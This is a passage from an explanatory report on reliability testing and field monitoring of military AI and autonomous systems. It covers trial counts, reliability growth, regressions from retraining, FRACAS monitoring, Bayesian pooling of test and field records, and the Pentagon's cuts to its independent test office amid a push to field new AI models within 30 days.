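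The Patriot record supports that only in part. People halted the batteries, and there was no mass fratricide. But the day after the Tornado shooting, a US pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto the pilot's F-16, and the F/A-18C shooting followed about a week later.

### The reply from high-reliability organizations

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied air traffic control, power companies and US Navy aircraft carriers, which ran complex and dangerous operations with few serious accidents. On a carrier, crews train constantly and check each other's work, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In a fast-moving situation, the person with the best knowledge can make the decision regardless of rank. The researchers concluded that good organization can keep accidents very rare even in systems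 that Perrow considered prone to them.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that automation has improved safety in nuclear plants and airliners, but that systems with fixed rules often do poorly in unfamiliar situations.

Critics reply that the successful organizations had advantages hard to reproduce in war. Carrier crews repeat the same landings thousands of times, while a unit with a new drone may have had only a few weeks of training and faces an enemy who changes tactics. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls that supported Perrow's pessimism, although none ended in an accidental nuclear explosion. In 2024 the Gettysburg, which had spent little time with the rest of its group, shot down a jet returning to a carrier,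 the kind of ship the Berkeley researchers had admired.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what counts as success. Perrow's claim that an accident will happen eventually is hard to refute, because however long a safe period lasts, an accident could still follow. For a mission estimate, it is more useful to ask how much good organization lowers the accident rate. Planners can also allow for causes of failure that nobody has listed. If 6 of a unit's last 100 missions failed for such reasons, they could multiply the 76 percent by 0.94, which gives 72 percent. This allowance is crude, but leaving it out assumes that no future mission will fail for an unlisted reason.

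### Degrading and recovering

The product treats every fault as the end of the mission, but many systems can continue with reduced performance or recover. *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment* (Gorman and Payne, 2019) describes this for uncrewed ships. It divides resilience into preventing a disruption, limiting the loss when one occurs, and restoring the ship's earlier capabilities.

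They argue that fault trees, diagrams that combine the chances of individual failures into the chance that the whole system fails, don't properly account for containment and recovery. A simple correction adds recovery to each factor:

chance of holding or recovering = p + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the chance that a part holds, and r is the share of its failures from which the system recovers in time. With invented recovery rates, the drone mission looks like this:

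| Source of failure | Holds | Share of failures recovered | Holds or recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | 0.92 | 25% | 0.940 |
| Perception | 0.95 | 40% | 0.970 |
| Operator interaction | 0.97 | 50% | 0.985 |
| Attack | 0.90 | 60% | 0.960 |

The estimated chance of mission success rises from 76 to 86 percent, although no part fails less often. But whatever causes a fault can also prevent recovery from it. If the drone recovers from attacks by asking its operator for a new route, a jammer that blocks the radio link also blocks the recovery. Without recovery from attacks, the estimated chance of success is 81 percent.

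Recovery time matters as well. A drone that needs 10 minutes to find its position again won't recover in time if its battery lasts only 6. Gorman and Payne therefore suggest models that track the system over time, such as fault trees with time limits or repeated simulations. Pan and colleagues likewise recommend measuring how long a system takes to detect a failure and recover from it.

The estimate also depends on how much performance the mission needs. Suppose a patrol boat covers its whole area on 70 percent of missions, half of it on 20 percent, and nothing on 10 percent. The boat succeeds 70 percent of the time if the commander needs the whole area covered, and 90 percent of the time if half is enough. Planners should set the minimum before the mission, because afterwards they will be tempted to lower it and count a failure as a partial success.

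Designers can build recovery into a separate part of the system. *Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Siil, 2021) proposes a resilience module for a robot submarine. The module checks the planned route beforehand, monitors the trip, issues warnings and small corrections, and can take over permanently as a last resort. Such a module adds protection only if it doesn't rely on the same faulty sensors as the software it monitors.

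Every backup also adds parts and interactions, which is Perrow's concern. The relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island was itself a safety device. A simple fallback, such as stopping the engine or returning along the outbound route, gives up more of the mission than a more complex one but leaves fewer combinations of faults to analyze.

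## Testing before fielding and monitoring afterwards

The probabilities in a mission estimate have to come from evidence. Before a system enters service, the best evidence is a series of trials, each a realistic mission that either succeeds or fails. Trials take time and money, so testers first work out how many they need.

### The number of failure-free trials

Suppose a system succeeds on each mission with probability R. If the missions are independent, it completes n of them in a row with probability Rⁿ. A system that succeeds 90 percent of the time completes 10 in a row about 35 percent of the time, so 10 successes are weak evidence that it is any better than that. Testers want an n so large that a system with a reliability below R would rarely pass. If C is the confidence they want, the condition is:

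Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since ln(R) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For a reliability of 95 percent and a confidence of 90 percent, this is −2.303 / −0.0513 = 44.9, so the system has to complete 45 trials without a failure. The number rises steeply with the reliability:

| Reliability to show | Trials for 90% confidence | Trials for 95% confidence |
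|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The 90 percent confidence means that a system less than 95 percent reliable would pass the test at most 10 percent of the time.

A test that requires 45 trials without a failure also rejects many good systems. A system that is 99 percent reliable passes only 64 percent of the time. If testers run 77 trials and allow one failure, that system passes 82 percent of the time, while a system less than 95 percent reliable still passes at most 10 percent of the time.

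The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that nobody changes the system between them. Driving past the same parked truck 45 times in one afternoon does not count as 45 trials, just as neighboring video frames do not count as separate test images. A language model, by contrast, can answer the same question differently each time, so Pan and colleagues suggest recording how often all of several repeated attempts succeed. A model with a 90 percent chance of being right on each independent attempt gets all of 8 attempts right only 43 percent of the time.

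### Rare conditions and enemy action

Each set of conditions in the operating envelope needs its own trials. A vehicle that has to work in desert, forest and towns, by day and by night, faces six sets of conditions. Showing 95 percent reliability in each takes 45 trials, or 270 in total, which is 90 days of testing at three trials a day. Spreading 45 trials across all six instead gives 7 or 8 in each, and 8 successes support a claim of only 75 percent reliability.

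The number of test conditions multiplies quickly. Four kinds of terrain, four of weather, three of light and three levels of jamming make 144 combinations, or 6,480 trials at 45 per combination. Combinatorial testing reduces the work by choosing trials that together cover many interactions. For these four factors, 16 trials can include every pair of settings, such as forest with heavy jamming. This is a good way to find faults that two conditions cause together, but one success per pair is far too little to measure reliability.

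Random trials may miss a rare condition. Suppose a vehicle works perfectly except in snow, when it always fails, and snow falls on 1 percent of missions. The vehicle would pass a test of 45 random trials 64 percent of the time, so testers have to deliberately include snow, whether natural or artificial.

Simulation can supply some of the missing trials. Browne and Bailey estimate that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases where a physical system might need few. Simulated results are only as reliable as the simulator is realistic, which testers can check by running some of the same missions in both the simulator and the field. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to make failures appear sooner: using the system more often, feeding it corrupted or hostile data, and putting it in harsher surroundings. The failure rate in such a test is a poor guide to the rate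 in ordinary service, but engineers can learn from the test what breaks first.

Testers can also take more risks with uncrewed systems. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the Pentagon adapt its test safety rules to these systems, because a crash endangers fewer people when nobody is on board.

None of these methods covers an enemy who uses a kind of jamming that the testers left out. Forty-five successes against one jammer, though good evidence about that jammer, are weak evidence that the system would succeed against another. The National Academies consider testing every possible hidden trigger intractable, so they propose testing the safeguard instead. Testers make the model fail through a simulated attack, then check whether the software that monitors it during missions detects the failure. This can show that the monitor detects a loss of performance, but not that it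 would detect every trigger.

### The limit on reliability growth

Most prototypes fail during testing, and developers fix what they find. *Reliability growth* is the improvement that results. Army planners and other reliability engineers estimate how far it can go with a short formula:

growth limit = MTBF / (1 − MS × FEF)

Here MTBF is the mean time between failures at the start of testing. MS, the management strategy, is the share of the failure rate due to failures that the developer tries to fix. FEF, the fix effectiveness factor, is the average share of those failures that the fixes remove.

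Suppose a drone starts with an MTBF of 20 hours, which is 50 failures per 1,000 hours. The developer addresses 95 percent of the failure rate, or 47.5 failures, and the fixes remove 80 percent of those, or 38. That leaves 12 failures per 1,000 hours, so the limit is about 83 hours:

20 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.8) = 20 / 0.24 ≈ 83

The chance of completing a 4-hour flight rises from 82 to 95 percent by the exponential formula. If the fixes removed only 60 percent of the failures they address, the limit would be 47 hours.

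More testing cannot push the drone past its limit, because testing only reveals faults. If the Army needs 200 hours and expects the same values of 0.95 and 0.8, the prototype has to start at 48 hours. The drone reaches its limit only after the developer finds every fault it intends to fix, which can take a very long time. For example, a failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 hours has a 39 percent chance of appearing in a 500-hour test.

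### Retraining as a repair

The growth formula assumes that a fix reduces one kind of failure without changing the others. This assumption is reasonable when a mechanic replaces a cracked bracket, since the new bracket won't affect the radio. But retraining changes the whole model, so it can fix one error and create another, as happened when Liezenga and colleagues retrained detectors on drone images.

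In the drone example, suppose the fixes are rounds of retraining that remove the same 38 failures per 1,000 hours but introduce 15 new ones. The drone then has 27 failures per 1,000 hours, and its MTBF is 37 hours instead of 83. If retraining introduced more than 38 new failures, the drone would be less reliable than before. A developer could lower FEF to allow for new failures, but these may be of kinds nobody has seen, so past fixes are a poor guide to their number.

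A retrained model can score higher on average yet fail on cases the old model got right. Suppose the old model is right on 900 of 1,000 test images. Retraining corrects 80 of its 100 errors but breaks 50 answers that were right, so the new model scores 930. If most of those 50 images show ambulances, the higher score hides a new failure to recognise ambulances. Developers should compare the two models image by image and keep every past failure in the test set. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI, warns that the same data can produce a different model each time, so even repeating the training without any change can introduce new errors.

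Civilian driving records show how hard it is to tell whether updates help. Pan and colleagues analyzed 479 disengagements, in which a self-driving car left autonomous mode, from four companies' tests on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They estimated that Waymo's disengagements per mile fell by about 2 percent a month. Under the usual assumption that disengagements are independent, this looked like a weak but real improvement. But the disengagements varied about twice as much as that assumption allows, and after correcting for this, the researchers could no longer distinguish the trend from no change. Cruise and Pony AI still showed improvement after the correction, while Zoox showed none.

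The analysis was possible because the companies reported their mileage. Raw counts of disengagements would have ranked them differently, since a company that drives more miles has more chances to fail. The rates still aren't a valid comparison of safety, because disengagements aren't crashes and a cautious company may have more of them.

### A monitoring tool for fielded systems

A system's record in service is the only evidence from its real users, terrain and enemy. Engineers usually collect it in a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). For a system with a learned model, such a tool could work in five steps:

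1. Record every mission, including the successes.
2. Classify the cause of each failure.
3. Watch for drift in the inputs and the results.
4. Restrict or withdraw the system when the record crosses a limit set in advance.
5. Retest after every change of model, data or software.

Suppose the developer of the invented reconnaissance vehicle from the scorecard example has since run the missing jamming tests. Suppose also that the vehicle has completed 45 desert trials without a failure, and that a brigade then uses it on 60 missions, 8 of which fail.

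If the brigade recorded only the 8 failures, it would learn very little because it could not calculate the failure rate. Eight failures in 60 missions is 13 percent, while 8 in 600 is about 1 percent. Each entry also needs the terrain, the weather, any jamming, and the model and software versions so that an analyst can sort the record later.

The 52 missions recorded as successes need checking too, because the operator may not have noticed a wrong label. Analysts could review the recordings of 10 of them, chosen at random. If they found one hidden failure, there would probably be several more among the rest, and the brigade should review them all.

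Classifying the causes could give this result:

| | Desert | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 40 | 20 |
| Failures from wrong labels | 0 | 5 |
| Failures from a lost radio link | 1 | 1 |
| Failures from the battery | 1 | 0 |
| Share of missions that failed | 5% | 30% |

The overall figure of 13 percent is not accurate for either place. The table suggests that the model never learned to recognize vehicles among trees, which a new battery would not fix. Some causes will remain uncertain, and analysts should be allowed to write "unknown" instead of blaming the operator by default.

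Drift is a gradual change in conditions or performance after testing, and failures are a late sign of it. Software can look for earlier signs by comparing the vehicle's inputs with the test data. If 10 percent of the test pictures were dark and 40 percent of this month's are, the vehicle is working outside its tested conditions, even if nothing has gone wrong. Pan and colleagues also recommend tracking how often a system withholds an answer and how often people overrule it. People can track these signals without knowing the right answer, but the signals don't show whether accuracy has suffered, and the National Academies call detecting such shifts a major challenge. To measure accuracy directly, the brigade could park a known vehicle in view every week and check how the system labels it.

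A limit on failures has to balance false alarms against missed problems. Suppose the vehicle normally fails on 5 percent of missions, and the brigade wants to know if the rate has risen to 15 percent. It checks the last 20 missions:

| Failures in 20 missions that raise an alarm | Chance of an alarm at the normal 5% | Chance of an alarm at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26% | 82% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 60% |
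| 4 or more | 2% | 35% |

No row does well on both measures, because 20 missions are too few to distinguish the two rates reliably. The brigade can resolve this by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. After two failures it might only send the recordings to an engineer, and after four it might confine the vehicle to the desert. It should suspend the recognition model at once after even one wrong label that nearly led to a strike on civilians. If a vehicle shows signs of tampering, the brigade should ground every vehicle with the same software.

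Setting these limits beforehand matters because a unit that relies on the vehicle will be reluctant to lose it. Soldiers may stop reporting failures if each report brings the vehicle closer to withdrawal. Recording failures automatically and letting someone outside the unit decide when to withdraw the vehicle both reduce the temptation to hide them.

Withdrawing a model is easier if an older one is ready to replace it. The Pentagon's manual says fielded systems should be able to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. But the older version may have weaknesses, such as a security flaw that the update fixed.

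For the last step, Pan and colleagues recommend that developers document each change and retest whatever it affects. An update need not require 270 new missions, because the developer can rerun thousands of stored pictures in minutes, then send the vehicle on trials only where the results differ or where the update was supposed to help. A new map color needs less testing than a new model. Someone independent should decide how much testing each change needs, because developers tend to think their changes are small.

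### Combining old evidence with new

The brigade now has 45 successful tests and a field record of 52 successes and 8 failures. The obvious step is to add them together. A simple way to estimate reliability starts from a *uniform prior*, which treats every reliability between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely before any missions. After s successes in n missions, the average estimate is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

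Pooling all the records gives (97 + 1) / (105 + 2), or about 92 percent. The field record alone gives (52 + 1) / (60 + 2), or about 85 percent. If the commander requires 90 percent, the vehicle passes on the pooled record but fails on the field record, which describes its actual use.

Pooling the test and field records is correct only if the vehicle was equally reliable in both, and it almost certainly wasn't. If it had been, the chance that all 8 failures would fall in the 60 field missions rather than the 45 tests would have been about 1 percent. The tests took place in the desert, while a third of the field missions were in forest. A larger test program would make the error worse. With 200 successful desert tests, the pooled estimate would be 97 percent, although the vehicle would be no more reliable in forest.

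Ignoring the tests is also a problem, because the field record is short and its 85 percent is uncertain. There is a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between about 77 and 92 percent. After only three field missions, the record would have provided almost no evidence. A compromise is to count each old test as a fraction of a mission. At one fifth each, the 45 tests count as 9 missions, and the estimate becomes 87 percent. The fraction is a judgment, which analysts should state openly and set before they see the field results. In this case, they can do better by estimating desert and forest missions separately. The desert tests are relevant to desert missions, and the forest estimate should rest on the 20 forest missions, which give about 68 percent.

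Frequent updates leave little field data on any one version. Suppose the developer had replaced the model after the first 40 missions, with 6 failures before the change and 2 in the 20 missions after it. The failure rate would have fallen from 15 to 10 percent, but one more failure after the change would have kept it at 15. If a new model arrives every month and the brigade flies 20 missions a month, each version will fly too few missions for anyone to estimate its field reliability precisely, which makes tests on stored data more important.

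### Official test rules

American policy already requires much of this testing and monitoring. The Department of Defense's manual, in force since December 2024, covers operational testing, in which testers independent of the developer try a system under realistic conditions. The test dataset must share no examples with the training data, include unfamiliar cases, and stay hidden from the developer. Testing continues after fielding, and each program needs a monitoring plan, criteria that trigger new tests, and a way to detect drift in time. Tests of survivability must include data poisoning and attempts to deceive or copy the model.

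The manual sets no general number of trials or required level of confidence. This is sensible because it covers a wide range of systems, but it leaves room for weak evidence. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until test methods for them mature. The language models that staffs now use for targeting and planning therefore fall outside the Pentagon's most specific rules for operational testing of AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier tests, done during development.

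NATO's approach is more general. The alliance's 2021 AI strategy lists reliability among its principles of responsible use. It calls for systems to be tested and assured for well-defined uses throughout their lives, through NATO or national certification procedures. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in 2024.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The American manual comes from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983 to oversee weapons tests independently of the armed services. Five months after the manual took effect, Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he justified the cut by saying that redundant and non-essential functions slowed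 the delivery of weapons, and he estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. The memo also ended the office's contractor support within a week.

Accounts of the size of the cut to the Pentagon's testing office differ because they count different things. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office had 94 people before the cut, 82 of them civilians. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programs.

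An August letter to Hegseth from members of the House and Senate armed services committees, released by Senator Warren's office (2026), includes more of GAO's findings. The letter argues for reversing the cuts, but it cites GAO page by page. The testing office's authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the programs it oversees from 265 to 173, so the number of programs per civilian post rose from about 2 to almost 6. The staff also lacked access to the central collection of test data for roughly two months, because a contractor had managed it.

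The shorter list affects autonomous weapons in particular. A Pentagon directive quoted by the National Academies has DOT&E evaluate whether such weapons have passed rigorous tests in realistic conditions, including enemy action, but only if the weapons are under its oversight. The totals don't show how many of the programs that left the list use AI. Another gap is the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes. Only 15 of about 110 efforts on that route were on the list in February 2026, and GAO raised the concern that the services might use the route to avoid operational tests.

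Outsiders can also see less of the results. According to the letter, all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts affected its testing. Congress has since required the department to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties.

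### The 30-day aim

In January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy memo for the Department of War made speed a formal goal and listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside slow contracting and hiring. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in law. Suppliers must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, a primary criterion for buying from them. Managers report how fast they deploy systems, but also how much the systems are used and how they affect missions.

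The Defense Department aims to field AI much faster than it has in the past. Microsoft took 18 months to bring GPT-4 to the government's top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The department has struggled to reach the new pace. It missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects, according to War on the Rocks, and has said nothing about the projects' status.

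A presidential memorandum in June repeated the 30-day aim and called for AI that is reliable and controllable. It ordered standard test methods and a reserve of outside experts, but War on the Rocks reports that it neither funded this work nor made any office responsible for it. The Pentagon's Responsible AI office took on much of the task and then lost staff to a resignation program. Meanwhile, the number of companies whose models the department allows on its most secret networks rose from one to eight.

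### The dispute over fast fielding

Supporters of speed argue that delay also harms soldiers, because if a new model is better than the one in use, every week of testing leaves them with the worse one. Enemies change their jamming and decoys within months, so a system that spends a year in testing may be reliable against threats that no longer exist. Field use also reveals faults that no test range would. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth says the department now treats obstacles in testing as operational risks. Critics accept part of this argument, and War on the Rocks calls the removal of many old barriers long overdue, noting that a single security approval can take 12 to 18 months.

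One argument against shortening tests is that the new model may be worse than the one it replaces. Operators stop using a tool when it makes unexplained errors, as they did with Maven's first algorithms in Somalia, and the time saved in testing is lost. War on the Rocks adds that the department relies on suppliers' own benchmarks, so it may not learn that a model is worse until the model is in use.

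Whether to field a new model at once or test it first depends on how likely it is to be better than the old one and how quickly monitoring would reveal that it is worse. As a rough example, suppose a force flies 10 missions a day and testing takes 90 days. If the new model succeeds 10 percentage points more often than the old one, waiting loses 90 successful missions. If it succeeds 10 points less often and nobody notices for 90 days, fielding it at once also loses 90. The force should then field it at once only if it is more likely to be better than worse. But if monitoring reveals the problem after 20 days, the loss is only 20 missions, and the force should field the model at once if the chance of an improvement is above about 18 percent.

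Monitoring therefore makes fast fielding defensible, but it requires the analysts, data and independent testers that the Pentagon has been cutting. The calculation also counts every failure as one lost mission, which is reasonable for a small drone that misses a truck but wrong for software that nominates a thousand targets in a day. A single fault in that software can affect many nominations and kill many people before anyone has 20 days of records.

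The 30-day aim suits some systems better than others. The reconnaissance vehicle's 270 trials, at three a day, would still be under way when the third new model arrived. A language model that drafts reports is much quicker to test because a computer can put thousands of questions to it overnight, though grading the answers takes longer. Grading the 2,302 answers needed to show 99.9 percent reliability, at 10 minutes each, takes about 384 hours, or roughly a week for ten analysts. Testing such tools within 30 days is feasible if the Pentagon employs enough analysts to do the grading.

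Better-organized tests could also save time. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers from the start of a program, test in repeated short rounds, and collect users' views throughout. The Pentagon fully agreed with 7 of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with 5, and rejected 1. According to the letter from members of Congress, the Pentagon had carried out none of the recommendations by August 2026.
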